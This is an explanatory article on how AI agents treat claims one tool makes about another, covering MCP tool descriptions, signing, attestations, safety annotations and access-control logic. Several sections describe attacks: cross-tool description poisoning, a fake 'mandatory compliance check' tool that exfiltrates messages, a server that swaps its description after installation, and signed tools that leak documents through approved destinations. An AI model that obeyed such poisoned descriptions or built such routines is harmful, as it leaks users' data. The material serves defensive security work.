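# How much an AI agent should believe what one component claims about another

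## Third-party claims and how they reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool might search the web, edit a file or send money. Besides requests from the people it works for, an agent reads a lot of other text: descriptions that publishers attach to their tools, the results of tool calls, documents, notes from earlier sessions, and messages from other agents. Anything that gives the agent such text is a component.

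Some of the text an agent reads makes claims about other components. A publisher may write in a tool's description that the tool has to run before another company's tool. A document may describe a website as reliable, or a reviewing agent may report that another agent's work is wrong. These are third-party claims, and the component a claim is about is its subject. An agent has to believe some of these claims to get many ordinary jobs right, but if it believed all of them, anyone able to write a tool description could steer it.

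### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so an agent also needs a program to carry out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or moving money. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt, the text the model will read, from the user's request and other material. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

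Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent handling a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Each step produces text that the model reads at the next step.

Instructions, tool definitions, the conversation and tool results all accumulate in the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. When the window is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces the older material with a summary. The summary may omit details from early in the session, possibly including which component supplied a particular statement.

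*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, divides what an agent does into belief, intention and permission. Belief is the agent's picture of the world, built from its context window. Intention is the plan it forms from that picture, and permission is what the surrounding system lets it do. Researchers can observe belief in what an agent answers and does, so the term doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. A tool's output enters the context and changes the agent's belief, which changes its next plan. A false statement about a tool can change the plan in the same way as a true one, and if the agent already has permission to make the resulting call, there may be no later check to stop it.

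### How tool descriptions reach the model

The model never receives a tool's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its model Claude receives only the schema that a developer supplied (a formal listing of the tool's inputs, with its name and description) and the result of each call. Before the first call, the agent therefore has little information about the tool except what its publisher wrote.

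Many of these descriptions now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that servers use to offer them tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance document from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

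The host is the application that runs the model, such as a code editor. Servers are programs that offer tools, and the host connects to each one through a separate client. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request, and the server replies with each tool's name, its inputs and usually a description in ordinary language. The worked example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* includes a weather tool that requires a location and accepts a choice of units. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into a single registry for the model.

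In Codex, little separates one publisher's text from another's. Bolin's example has a single list containing Codex's own tools for running commands and planning, OpenAI's web search, and a weather tool from an outside server. OpenAI's system places this list before the user's message in the prompt.

Under the Model Context Protocol design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. But tool descriptions from separate servers still end up in the same context window. *Jumping the line*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that a description can therefore change how an agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool being described. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) calls the deliberate version of this cross-tool description poisoning. An attacker writes false text into one tool's description so that the agent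 misuses a different tool, and can leave the first tool's code unchanged.

Some newer hosts give the model a search tool and add full tool definitions only as the model finds them. Anthropic now does this by default for Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. The MCP guide for host developers puts loading every definition in a large collection at about 150,000 tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text), and loading only what a task requires at about 2,000. With search, an irrelevant description may never reach the model. This protection is partial because the search can match words in the descriptions, so a description that mentions payments is likely to turn up when an agent looks for a way to pay.

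Servers can also send a block of general instructions, which the host may put into the system prompt, the part of the prompt that ranks highest in OpenAI's ordering. Model Context Protocol (2025) recommends using these instructions to explain how tools relate to each other, and Microsoft (2025) uses them to describe its preferred ways of working with its Azure cloud service. The standard therefore provides a place for one component to make claims about another.

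Claims also arrive inside tool results. These can include reports from other agents. When an agent built with Anthropic's kit hands part of a job to a second agent, it receives the second agent's final message as a tool result.

### Kinds of third-party claim

The main kinds differ in what would make them true, and so in how an agent could check them.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Order and dependency | A login tool's description tells the agent to log in before it changes an alarm |
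| Safety | A scanning tool reports that a file converter never alters the original file |
| Quality | A publisher writes that its search tool gives better results than a rival's |
| Identity | A directory lists a server as a bank's official one |
| Vouching for a source | A web page calls a price database accurate and up to date |
| Fault-finding | A reviewing agent reports an error in another agent's calculation |

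Claims about the order in which tools must run can rest on different grounds. *ParaAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that run several tools at once, includes a procedure for judging whether one call must finish before another. The later tool may need a value that only the earlier one can supply, such as a customer number the user never gave, or a state that the earlier tool creates. Or the two tools may tend to appear in that order, although the later one would work alone. To count a dependency as hard, the judge has to name the exact input that is missing and the output that fills it. An agent could require the same evidence when a tool's publisher says that another tool must run first.

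This test covers only how the software works, but the order of steps can also depend on a rule. *Think Twice Before You Act* describes a verification tool whose description requires an identity check before any financial operation, and a bank tool whose description mentions only moving funds. The transfer might well go through without the check, but the bank would still have good reason to require it.

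Most safety claims are labels that publishers put on their own tools. One of MCP's standard labels marks a tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns that a server can carry this label and still delete the user's files. A safety claim about somebody else's tool has the same weakness, and its author may also not know how that tool works.

It can be hard to tell from text alone which component is meant. The Model Context Protocol specification notes that two servers may each offer a tool named "search" and may even share a name themselves. The NSA describes attackers who exploited such collisions to get their own code loaded in place of the intended tool.

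### Why neither blanket rule works

The simplest policy, believing whatever a description contains, leaves an agent open to deception. *VIGIL* (2026), a paper on defending agents, includes a test tool built to exploit this policy. The tool's documentation describes it as a mandatory compliance check to run before the agent reads any data, but its code copies messages to an outside server and returns a false approval without checking anything. An agent that complied would see a successful result and carry on.

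In a demonstration that NSA recounts, researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server's descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. The server showed a harmless description at installation, so a careful review at that point would have found nothing wrong, and it switched to the harmful description after its second use.

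An agent that ignored every third-party claim would avoid these traps but lose knowledge it needs. One example of a useful instruction in Model Context Protocol's 2025 post is to authenticate before fetching anything. Another, from a database server, is that the agent needs a separate file system server's writing tool to keep a local copy of exported data. GitHub (2025), which hosts software projects, added instructions to its own server so that models would use its tools in the order their dependencies require.

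The 2025 post also reports a small test of whether such instructions help. In 40 sessions, models reviewed a proposed code change on GitHub, and a session succeeded if the model opened a draft review, added comments to particular lines and then submitted it. GPT-5-Mini succeeded in 8 of 10 sessions with an instruction describing this order and in 2 of 10 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 9 of 10 with the instruction and 10 of 10 without it. *Server Instructions in Practice*, an unofficial guide from modelcontextprotocol.info, calculated that chance alone would rarely produce the gap for GPT-5-Mini (p = 0.023) but could easily produce the pooled result for both models (p = 0.155). Both are 2025 models, and the person who ran the test also wrote the instruction, which spelled out the same order that counted as success. The test suggests that true claims about order can help a model that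 would otherwise go wrong, though another model may not need them.

MCP's designers argued over the same choice when they added the safety labels. MCP's account of the discussion quotes Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, who questioned what a host could do with information it could not trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted hosts to ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The specification calls every label a hint, tells hosts to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves each host to decide how much weight to give them. Most hosts have not made that decision and instead trust any server that a user has installed.

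### The audit tool and the payments tool

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One publisher provides the payments tool, which takes a payee, an amount and a reference. Another publisher provides an audit tool and has written in that tool's description that it must run before any payment. The payments tool's description contains nothing about audits. An employee asks the agent to pay an invoice, and both descriptions are in the agent's context window.

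The same sentence about audits could appear in several different situations. The company's finance department may have bought the audit tool and made it compulsory. The audit publisher may sincerely recommend an audit that nobody requires, or may charge for each call and want more of them. Or the audit tool may send invoice details to a stranger, much as the test tool in *VIGIL* did with messages. Checking the payments tool's inputs helps a little. None of them calls for an audit number, so the tool does not seem to need a value from the audit, but company policy could still require the audit.

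To decide what to do, the agent has to establish who wrote the sentence. The host can identify which connection delivered it, but a server's name proves little about the company behind it, which is why some publishers sign their descriptions cryptographically. Even if the audit publisher did write the sentence, it may not have any standing to make rules for payments. The payments publisher can explain what its own tool requires, and the employer can decide how its money leaves the account, but the audit publisher has neither role.

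How likely the claim is to be true is separate from whether the party has standing to make it. A party can accurately pass on the employer's rule without having any standing, and having standing doesn't prevent it from being mistaken or out of date. The likelihood depends on how much more often publishers write such a sentence when an audit is required than when it is not.

Meanwhile the invoice is due. The agent could ask the employee or look for the company's payment policy. It could also run the audit tool right away, but it would have to share the payment details before knowing who will receive them.

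## Establishing who made a claim: signatures, manifests and provenance

The name on a server's connection is whatever its operator typed, so the company's agent can't use it to tell who wrote the sentence about audits. Software publishers have faced the same problem for decades, and digital signatures solve part of it. The publisher attaches to each release a short value that only the holder of a secret key could have computed, and the user's computer checks that value before installing the release.

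MCP requires neither a cryptographic identity for servers nor a check that their content is intact, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to the protocol. Hosts recognise a server by its web address or its location on disk. Among other remedies, the paper proposes that publishers sign their manifests, the files that describe a tool and list its contents.

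### Signing a tool release

Suppose the audit publisher is about to release version 1.4.0 of its tool. It first runs the package through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the number can identify the package's exact contents.

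The publisher then writes the manifest. An example in Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, one software project's documentation, contains a name, a version number, the publisher's name, a fingerprint of the publisher's key and the hash of the contents. A manifest can also list the files the tool may read and the internet addresses it will contact. If the host will rely on it for claims about other tools, the manifest should also cover the tool's description, because that is what the model reads.

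Two programs can write the same manifest with its fields in a different order, which gives the two versions different hashes. To avoid this, the signer and the checker both put the manifest into a standard form before hashing it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) does this by sorting the field names alphabetically. Bernstein also includes a tag for the kind of document, so that nobody can take a signature from another kind of document and attach it to a manifest.

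The publisher then signs the manifest. It has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, uses the private key and the manifest to produce a 64-byte signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the manifest, but producing a signature that fits a different manifest requires the private key.

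The host stores the publisher's public key when the user first approves the tool, and afterwards it accepts only releases signed with the matching private key. This practice, called pinning, prevents the host from accepting a release that an impostor signed with its own key. It depends on getting the right key the first time, perhaps from an administrator or the publisher's website. If an attacker supplies the first key, the host will accept the attacker's later releases and reject the real publisher's.

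Each time the host loads the tool, it recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature against the pinned key. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server changed its description after installation. If the description had been signed, the host would have detected the mismatch when it repeated the comparison. An attacker who held the key could have signed the second description too, but it would have arrived as a new release, and the host could have asked the user to review it again.

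### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the matching private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the audit publisher wrote the sentence about audits, the host must also assume that the key belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen it.

A valid signature lets the host record the sentence as "the audit publisher says that an audit must come first", which is the form used in formal logics of access control. The sentence may still be false, since the check also succeeds when the publisher signs a false statement. The signature also doesn't show whether the audit publisher has the authority to make rules for payments.

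Signed code may also be harmful. In 2024 the maintainer's own signed releases of XZ, a widely used compression library, contained a backdoor. An MCP package can change in the same way. In 2025 an update to the email tool postmark-mcp began copying its users' messages. A signature covers whatever is in the package, including hidden code and any compromised component the publisher bundled by mistake.

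### A signed tool with a hidden routine

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a properly signed tool can do. They built a tool that correctly read the text in scanned documents. It also had a hidden routine that kept documents from earlier calls and added them to the tool's next request to an outside text-recognition service. That service was on the list of approved destinations because the tool needed it for its normal work.

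In the test session, the agent made six calls. It summarised personnel and board documents, sent an invoice to the recognition service and posted a press summary. The service had permission to receive finance documents but not personnel or board documents. Each protected document contained a random marker, called a canary, so that the researchers could recognise its contents wherever they appeared.

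The team ran the session under MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defence from Meta that limits the files, programs and destinations a tool can reach. Two markers reached the recognition service in all three trials under each of the defence's seven configurations. Four of those configurations blocked a cruder tool that tried to send data straight to an unlisted address, so their network controls were working. The markers still got through because the hidden routine sent them to a permitted destination. Three trials per configuration is a small number, but the routine follows a fixed procedure, so more trials would probably have given the same result.

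Aun and colleagues then ran 51 attack cases three times each under six arrangements. Every malicious release had a valid signature from the pinned key and did its advertised job. In the table, the second, third and fourth rows each add a protection to the arrangement above.

| Arrangement | Runs in which protected data leaked, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
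| Also labels on each reply that limit where its data may go | 108 (70.6%) |
| Also limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| Also a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution without separate copies for each recipient | 9 (5.9%) |
| Germline execution | 0 detected |

The host in the first row took all the precautions described so far, and data still leaked in about three quarters of the runs. In six of those 114 runs, the agent itself had passed the data on. The three-quarters figure is not an estimate of how often signed tools leak data in practice, because the researchers chose only malicious tools.

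Germline execution is the team's own defence. It starts every call from a clean copy of the tool that has never held user data, gives that copy only the documents the call's recipient may receive, and then discards it. If a call has two recipients with different permissions, a separate copy runs for each. The hidden code still runs, but it has no documents that the recipient isn't allowed to receive. The fifth row is an ablation, a test with one part of the system removed. In it, a single copy received all the documents, and some leaked again. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and the harmless tasks succeeded under all six arrangements.

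The zero-leak result has limits. The researchers wrote the malicious tools themselves and could detect only their own markers. They also studied only leaks, so the test did not cover a signed tool that sent a harmful command to an approved service. And the host can make clean copies only of a tool that runs on its own machine.

The experiment also shows that a quick inspection might reveal little. After the researchers disguised the code of the 52 malicious releases, an automatic scan flagged only one. A trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28 but missed tools whose hidden routines waited for a later call or a particular document.

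Signatures were more useful for working out who was responsible after an attack. For three of the malicious releases, germline execution produced a record that an outsider could check by rerunning the signed release with the same inputs. If the tool is deterministic, this check proves that its requests to a service depended on documents the service isn't allowed to see. Germline execution stopped those requests from being sent. The signature ties the behaviour to the publisher's key, so the publisher would have trouble blaming somebody else's code.

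### Signed statements by builders and reviewers

Other parties can also sign statements, called attestations, about a release. The in-toto project has a common format for them, which includes the hash of the software, the kind of statement, its content and the signature. A build service can attest that it made a package from a particular version of the source code, and a security company can attest that it reviewed the package.

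An attestation is a third-party claim, but it is better than a sentence in a tool description because its author is identifiable and it covers one exact version of the software. A reviewer's attestation for version 1.4.0 of the payments tool doesn't apply to version 1.4.1, which has a different hash. The audit tool's sentence about "any payment" doesn't specify which payments tool it covers.

In-toto lets a project's owner sign a plan for producing the software that lists the steps and the people or machines allowed to perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The user's computer can then check that the right parties carried out every step and that no file changed between steps.

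SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for one part of this record, the build. At its lowest level, the publisher only has to describe how it built the package. Higher levels require a hosted build service to sign that description and to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose software it builds. This helps when a package differs from the public source code, as in the XZ backdoor, part of which was in the released package but not in the public repository.

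An old release's signature stays valid, so an attacker could offer a user last year's version, which has a known flaw. To prevent this, a publisher using TUF (The Update Framework) also signs short-lived statements of which release is current. The publisher divides the signing duties among several keys, so that stealing one is not enough to take over the whole system.

Sigstore removes much of the work of managing signing keys. A developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log. Users can see which account signed a package, and the account's owner can search the log for signatures they did not make.

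Aun and colleagues note that all this evidence about authors and build steps can be accurate for a package that contains hidden code. A build service can correctly compile malicious source code and sign a true statement that it did so. A reviewer's attestation is more direct evidence of whether the code is safe, but its value depends on how thorough and independent the reviewer was.

When a tool runs on the publisher's computers, the host never receives the code and can't hash it. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends remote attestation for these cases. A protected area of the processor measures the code it has loaded, and the host checks a signed report of the measurement before sending any data. The host can then refuse a server whose code differs from the approved version. The guidance warns that attestation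 doesn't protect against flaws in the approved code or against some physical attacks on the hardware.

The same guidance tells organisations to require signed code for every MCP server before installation, restrict which signing keys they accept, and pin each software dependency to a specific hash. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and concluded that signing and attestation are mature in other areas of computer security but only weakly integrated into research on agents.

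### MCP's safety labels

MCP's labels for tools, called annotations, are unsigned statements by a server about its own tools. The standard set contains a display title and four hints about behaviour, and Model Context Protocol suggests what a host might do with each hint.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server leaves it out | Possible response by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
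| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat the output with suspicion |

By default, a tool with no labels counts as one that may destroy things and contact outsiders. A server can gain from lying only by making a tool look safer than it is. If it falsely marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary warning, but if it falsely marks a destructive tool as read-only, the user may lose files. A host can therefore act on an alarming label from any server and question only the reassuring ones.

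Hosts are supposed to distrust these hints unless they trust the server, and Spahr-Summers had asked what use the hints were in that case. In a fuller answer in March 2026, the maintainers accepted that a host shouldn't act on a read-only hint from an untrusted server, because skipping confirmation makes sense only if the host believes the hint. A display title is safer to use, since the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen.

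The Model Context Protocol's maintainers still see uses for hints from servers that a host has reason to trust, such as a company's internal servers. A hint can also be one of several inputs to a set of rules, such as one that blocks tools that contact outside systems once the agent has read private data. Where safety depends on a statement being true, the maintainers regard it as a contract that should be enforced through permissions, network controls or the software that runs the tool.

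This is a reasonable answer, but the host must still find out whether a server deserves trust, and a signature provides only part of that information. Hosts also made little use of the labels. In March 2026, none showed them when asking a user to approve an action. The closest thing in regular use was a read-only mode on GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

None of the four hints refers to another publisher's tool. If the audit publisher wants to claim that payments need an audit, it has to do so in ordinary text.

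### Proposals for trust labels and signing

In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. The most relevant here is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. It would label the results that tools return. According to a summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a discussion of a related proposal, the labels would mark private or sensitive data, report signs of malicious activity and record where the data came from. Sensitivity labels would stay with the data as it moved between agent sessions. The record of origin would help an agent trace a claim to its source, though a dishonest server could falsify the record.

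Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of a group that Morrow and Reichel lead, listed SEP-1913 as a draft in April 2026. The group can recommend changes but cannot make them. In late November, Model Context Protocol still listed the relation between annotations and trust among the group's open questions. The project's index of accepted and final proposals from the same period lists no proposal with trust annotations or tool signing in its title.

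The major revision of July 2026 removed the opening handshake between hosts and servers, and each request now carries the identity of the application making it. In Model Context Protocol's example, this identity is a name and version number in plain text.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal from outside the project's own process, describes a layer that would wrap MCP's messages in signed envelopes, sign tool definitions and give each agent a cryptographic passport. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its second version dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027.

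### Who signs what in three designs

Several research designs from 2026 add signatures to agents' tools. They differ in who signs and in what the signature covers.

Metere began with the problem of letting an agent use Google's Gmail server without giving it every tool there. In this design, a server's operator publishes a short signed statement that identifies the server and gives the highest sensitivity of data it may handle. The host keeps a list of approved keys and the sensitivity levels each one is approved for. A valid signature from a key approved only for internal data doesn't allow a server to handle restricted data.

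After admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on a fixed list for that server. In the Gmail example, the agent can search messages and draft replies, but if it tries to delete everything, the host refuses the request before it reaches the network. Google publishes no signed statement for its server, so Metere's software includes a signed extension that registers the server and its permitted tools. The signed statement contains no tool descriptions, and Metere treats later changes to those descriptions as a separate problem. The design also leaves other software to control how an admitted server behaves.

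Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, puts the signature on the agent's certificate. The issuer lists each of the agent's tools with an identifier *s*, a version *v*, a hash *h* and a set of permissions *P*. It arranges the list in a standard form and computes a single hash for all *n* tools:

*H* = SHA-256({(*s*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *v*ₙ, *h*ₙ, *P*ₙ)})

The certificate contains *H*. When the agent requests access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses if it doesn't match *H*. In one of the paper's examples, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. An ordinary identity certificate would remain valid, but under Zhou's design the agent loses access until someone authorises the new set of tools.

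For an open-source tool, *h* is the hash of the source code, but for a closed-source tool it is the hash of only the public information (the name, version and list of inputs). The publisher of a closed-source tool could therefore change its code without changing *H*. The certificate shows that the issuer approved this set of tools, but it is not evidence that their publishers' claims are true.

In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the tool's provider signs a credential stating that a particular agent may use its tool. The credential contains that agent's cryptographic identifier, so another agent can't copy it and present it as its own. An agent that advertises access to the payments tool would need the payments provider's signature to back up the claim. The paper sets out an architecture and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later work.

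| Design | Who signs | What the signature covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metere | Server operator, with a key that the host's owner has approved | The server's identity and the sensitivity of data it may handle | How the server behaves once admitted |
| Zhou | Issuer of the agent's certificate | The agent's complete set of tools | What closed-source tools do |
| Zou and colleagues | Tool provider | Which agent may use the tool | Whether the tool's description is true |

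*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026) describes a broader architecture that also keeps these questions separate. Xu argues that a description alone doesn't establish who controls a tool, who may use it or whether it is fit to call. The design uses separate credentials for registering a resource and for publishing it.

### Whose signature should count for payments

Suppose the audit publisher signs its manifest, including the sentence that an audit must come before any payment. The host checks the signature against the pinned key and finds it valid. The agent can now set aside the possibility that an impostor wrote the sentence or that someone altered it on the way. It still can't tell whether the company requires the audit.

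If the payments publisher's signed manifest contains the same requirement, the agent has better reason to believe it. The payments publisher wrote the code that accepts or rejects a payment, so it should know whether the tool needs an audit first. It also has less to gain from inventing the requirement, because an unnecessary step makes its own product slower and more expensive to use. This second reason would disappear if the audit publisher paid the payments publisher a commission.

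The payments publisher's knowledge and motives make the claim more credible, and the signature lets the agent rely on them. Without a signature, the audit publisher could write that the payments publisher requires an audit, or an attacker could set up a server under the payments publisher's name. To forge the signed claim, either would have to steal the payments publisher's key or get the host to pin the wrong key.

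The payments publisher's signature is weaker evidence if the requirement is supposed to come from company policy. The publisher knows how its tool works but may never have seen the employer's spending rules. The finance department could sign a policy that requires an audit before each payment and includes the hash of the approved audit tool. The agent could then check that the rule came from its employer and that the audit tool it was offered is the approved one.

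## Deciding who may speak about what

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) presents a logic for computers that receive statements and requests from many parties over a network. The paper distinguishes authentication, which establishes who made a statement, from authorisation, which establishes whom the computer trusts on that matter. After the host has checked the audit publisher's signature, it still needs a rule for deciding whether that publisher may speak about payments.

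In the logic, a principal is anything that can make a statement, including people, companies, machines, cryptographic keys and groups. If *A* is a principal and *s* is a statement, the formula "*A* says *s*" means that the computer can proceed as though *A* had made the statement.

### Recording a statement and accepting it

The logic has no rule for inferring *s* from "*A* says *s*". A year later, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues defined "says" precisely using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Their model links each principal to a set of worlds, and "*A* says *s*" is true when *s* holds in every world in *A*'s set. The actual world need not be in that set, so *A* can say *s* when *s* is false.

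To accept the statement, the computer needs a further assumption, "*A* controls *s*". This is shorthand for a conditional:

*A* controls *s* = if *A* says *s*, then *s*

Together, "*A* says *s*" and "*A* controls *s*" imply *s*. An access control list, which a server consults before granting a request, is a set of assumptions of the form "*A* controls *s*". For example, if Alice owns a file, the server's list records that she controls the statement that the file should be deleted.

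The statement "read file foo" is a command, and commands are neither true nor false. Lampson and colleagues therefore interpret it as "it would be a good thing to read file foo", which can be true or false. Their logic uses "controls" both when a server trusts Alice on a fact, and so believes her, and when it trusts her on a command, and so obeys her.

The logic also lets the host draw conclusions from what a principal says. Suppose the audit publisher says that payments need an audit, and that if they do, the agent should call the publisher's tool. The host can then conclude that the audit publisher says the agent should call the tool. However long the publisher's argument is, the host still attributes its conclusion to the publisher.

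### Passing authority on

If *A* speaks for *B*, the computer can treat anything *A* says as though *B* had said it too. This gives *A* the authority of *B*, because if *B* controls *s* and *A* says *s*, then *B* says *s*, and so *s* follows. A publisher's signing key speaks for the publisher, so when a signature check succeeds, the computer can treat the signed statement as the publisher's. The relation is also transitive, so if a key speaks for an employee and the employee speaks for the finance department, the key speaks for the department.

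Lampson and colleagues propose a handoff rule, under which a principal *B* can create this relation by saying that *A* speaks for *B*. They justify the rule by noting that *A* could otherwise ask *B* to make each statement directly, with the same effect as long as *B* was competent and available.

The audit publisher can't use the handoff rule to give itself authority. If it announces that it speaks for the payments publisher, the announcement has no effect, because it has to come from the payments publisher or from someone who already speaks for it.

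The audit publisher might instead write that the payments publisher requires an audit. The host should record this as a quotation, "the audit publisher says that the payments publisher says an audit is required". Lampson and colleagues warn that whoever quotes another party could be mistaken or lying. Abadi and colleagues therefore prefer that a representative present a certificate in which the party it represents delegates authority to it. Even then, the computer deciding whether to grant a request can consider both identities. In one of their examples, a user has logged in to a workstation known to be malicious, and the file server refuses to let the workstation read the user's files.

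### Limiting authority to a subject

In its full form, "speaks for" covers every subject. If the audit publisher spoke for the payments publisher without limits, it could also say which inputs the payments tool takes, or that repeating a payment is safe. It could even use the handoff rule to let another company speak for the payments publisher.

The handoff rule causes particular trouble with groups. Suppose a company keeps a group of approved publishers whose members each speak for the group. Under the rule, any member could approve a new publisher. For this reason, Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt the rule in general. Lampson and colleagues kept it for simplicity but recommended assuming only some instances of it.

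They also described narrower forms of the relation, such as speaking for someone only on read requests or only on statements about one file. In 2000, Jon Howell and David Kotz developed this idea into a relation called "speaks for regarding", which applies only to a specified set of statements. With it, the payments publisher could let the audit publisher speak about audits and keep control of everything else.

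A delegation can also be limited in time. Lampson and colleagues give each certificate a lifetime, and a conclusion lasts only as long as the shortest-lived certificate it depends on. A delegation from last year's business partner would expire without anyone having to cancel it.

### The audit claim, step by step

Let *a* be the statement "the payments tool works only after an audit has run". The company that runs the host has decided that the payments publisher controls *a*, because that publisher wrote the tool. The company has made no such decision for the audit publisher. If the payments publisher delegated its control of *a*, the host could reason as follows.

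| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The audit publisher says *a* | The audit tool's signed description |
| 2 | The payments publisher controls *a* | The company's list |
| 3 | The payments publisher says that the audit publisher speaks for it on *a* | A signed delegation |
| 4 | The audit publisher speaks for the payments publisher on *a* | Step 3 and the handoff rule, which the host accepts for this subject |
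| 5 | The payments publisher says *a* | Steps 1 and 4 |
| 6 | *a* | Steps 2 and 5 |

The running example has no delegation, so step 3 is missing and the host can't reach steps 4 to 6. The host records that the audit publisher made the claim but doesn't accept the claim itself. If the payments publisher makes the statement, the host gets step 5 directly, without a delegation.

The employer controls statements about its own payment policy, and it can require two departments to agree on them. The logic treats "finance and security" as a single principal that says only what both departments say. The employer can give that pair control of those statements without giving either department control alone.

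The host can follow every rule and still accept something false. If the payments publisher is wrong about its own tool, step 6 is false, because "controls" is the assumption that the publisher is right. Lampson and colleagues argue that the logic is still useful in that case, because it leaves a clear record of the assumptions, so someone can find the one that failed.

Failing to prove *a* is also not evidence that *a* is false. This matters little for a server that guards files. Lampson and colleagues design theirs so that when an untrusted part fails, the server may wrongly refuse a request but won't wrongly grant one. The paying agent has no equally safe option. If it skips a needed audit, it may pay a fraudulent invoice, and if it runs an unneeded one, it may give invoice details to a stranger.

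### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. The computer's compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used permission it held for one purpose to carry out a request from someone who lacked that permission.

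An agent that can make payments is in a similar position. The audit publisher can't read the company's invoices, but the agent can, and a sentence in a tool description may lead the agent to use its access for the publisher's benefit.

The logic partly solves this by tracking who is behind each request. If the compiler had presented its request as "the compiler, quoting this user", the file system could have checked its list for that combination and refused. Abadi and colleagues also describe roles that a principal adopts to reduce its own powers. A machine can take on a weak role before it runs untrusted software, and the software can't recover the machine's full powers from inside that role.

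Labelling requests in this way is harder for an agent. An ordinary program can record which user supplied a file name because its code handles that name separately. A language model reads every description in the same context window and produces a single tool call, with no reliable record of which sentence led to it. The request that the agent sends to the payments tool therefore doesn't show whether the employee or the audit publisher prompted it.

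### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version assigns each instruction a level of authority based on its source (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Source | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Root rules |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Root and system instructions |
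| User | The person using the application, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text, files or images in any message | Not applicable |

The model gathers the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. Each instruction has the authority level of the section or message that contains it. The model then sets aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, is replaced by a later message at the same level, or seems to be a mistake. It treats instructions in tool results and quoted text only as information, unless a higher level has delegated authority to them.

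In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives the model a customer's quoted preferences and tells it to use them for style but to ignore anything that would change the substance of its answers. The customer's text asks the model to use a particular closing phrase and to grant any shipping discount requested. The model should use the phrase and refuse the discount. In the terms of the logic, the developer has delegated a single subject, so the quoted text speaks for the developer only on style.

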